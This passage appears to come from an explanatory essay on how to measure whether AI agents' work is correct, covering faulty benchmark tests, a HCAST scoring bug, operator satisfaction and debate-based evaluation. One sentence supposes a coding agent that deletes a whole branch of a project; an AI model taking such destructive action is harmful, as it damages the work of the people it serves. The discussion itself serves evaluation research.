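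If the company runs these checks on every proposal, neither deference nor selective checking can affect the result. Any remaining error comes mainly from the specification. The Qwen Team found that some tests checked features unrelated to the written task, and some required the agent to reproduce a spelling mistake. Tasks its model never solved were much more likely to have such faults, so a low score may partly reflect bad tests. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in the HCAST benchmark that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 16% too low. They also point out that a test of the final result gives the same score to a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of the project. Distinguishing these failures requires reading the record of what the agent did.

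Other proposals have no correct answer to test for. An auditor can judge whether a plan keeps to the budget, but not whether the operator likes it. The company can ask the operator again after a month of working with the result, which gives a more considered opinion but still measures satisfaction rather than correctness.

Correctness is hardest to measure when a right answer exists but no available reviewer can establish it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes evaluating models through adversarial exchanges instead of an answer key, then ranking them by fitting a statistical model to the outcomes. This can show that one model's answers withstand criticism better than another's, but not what share of either model's answers are correct.
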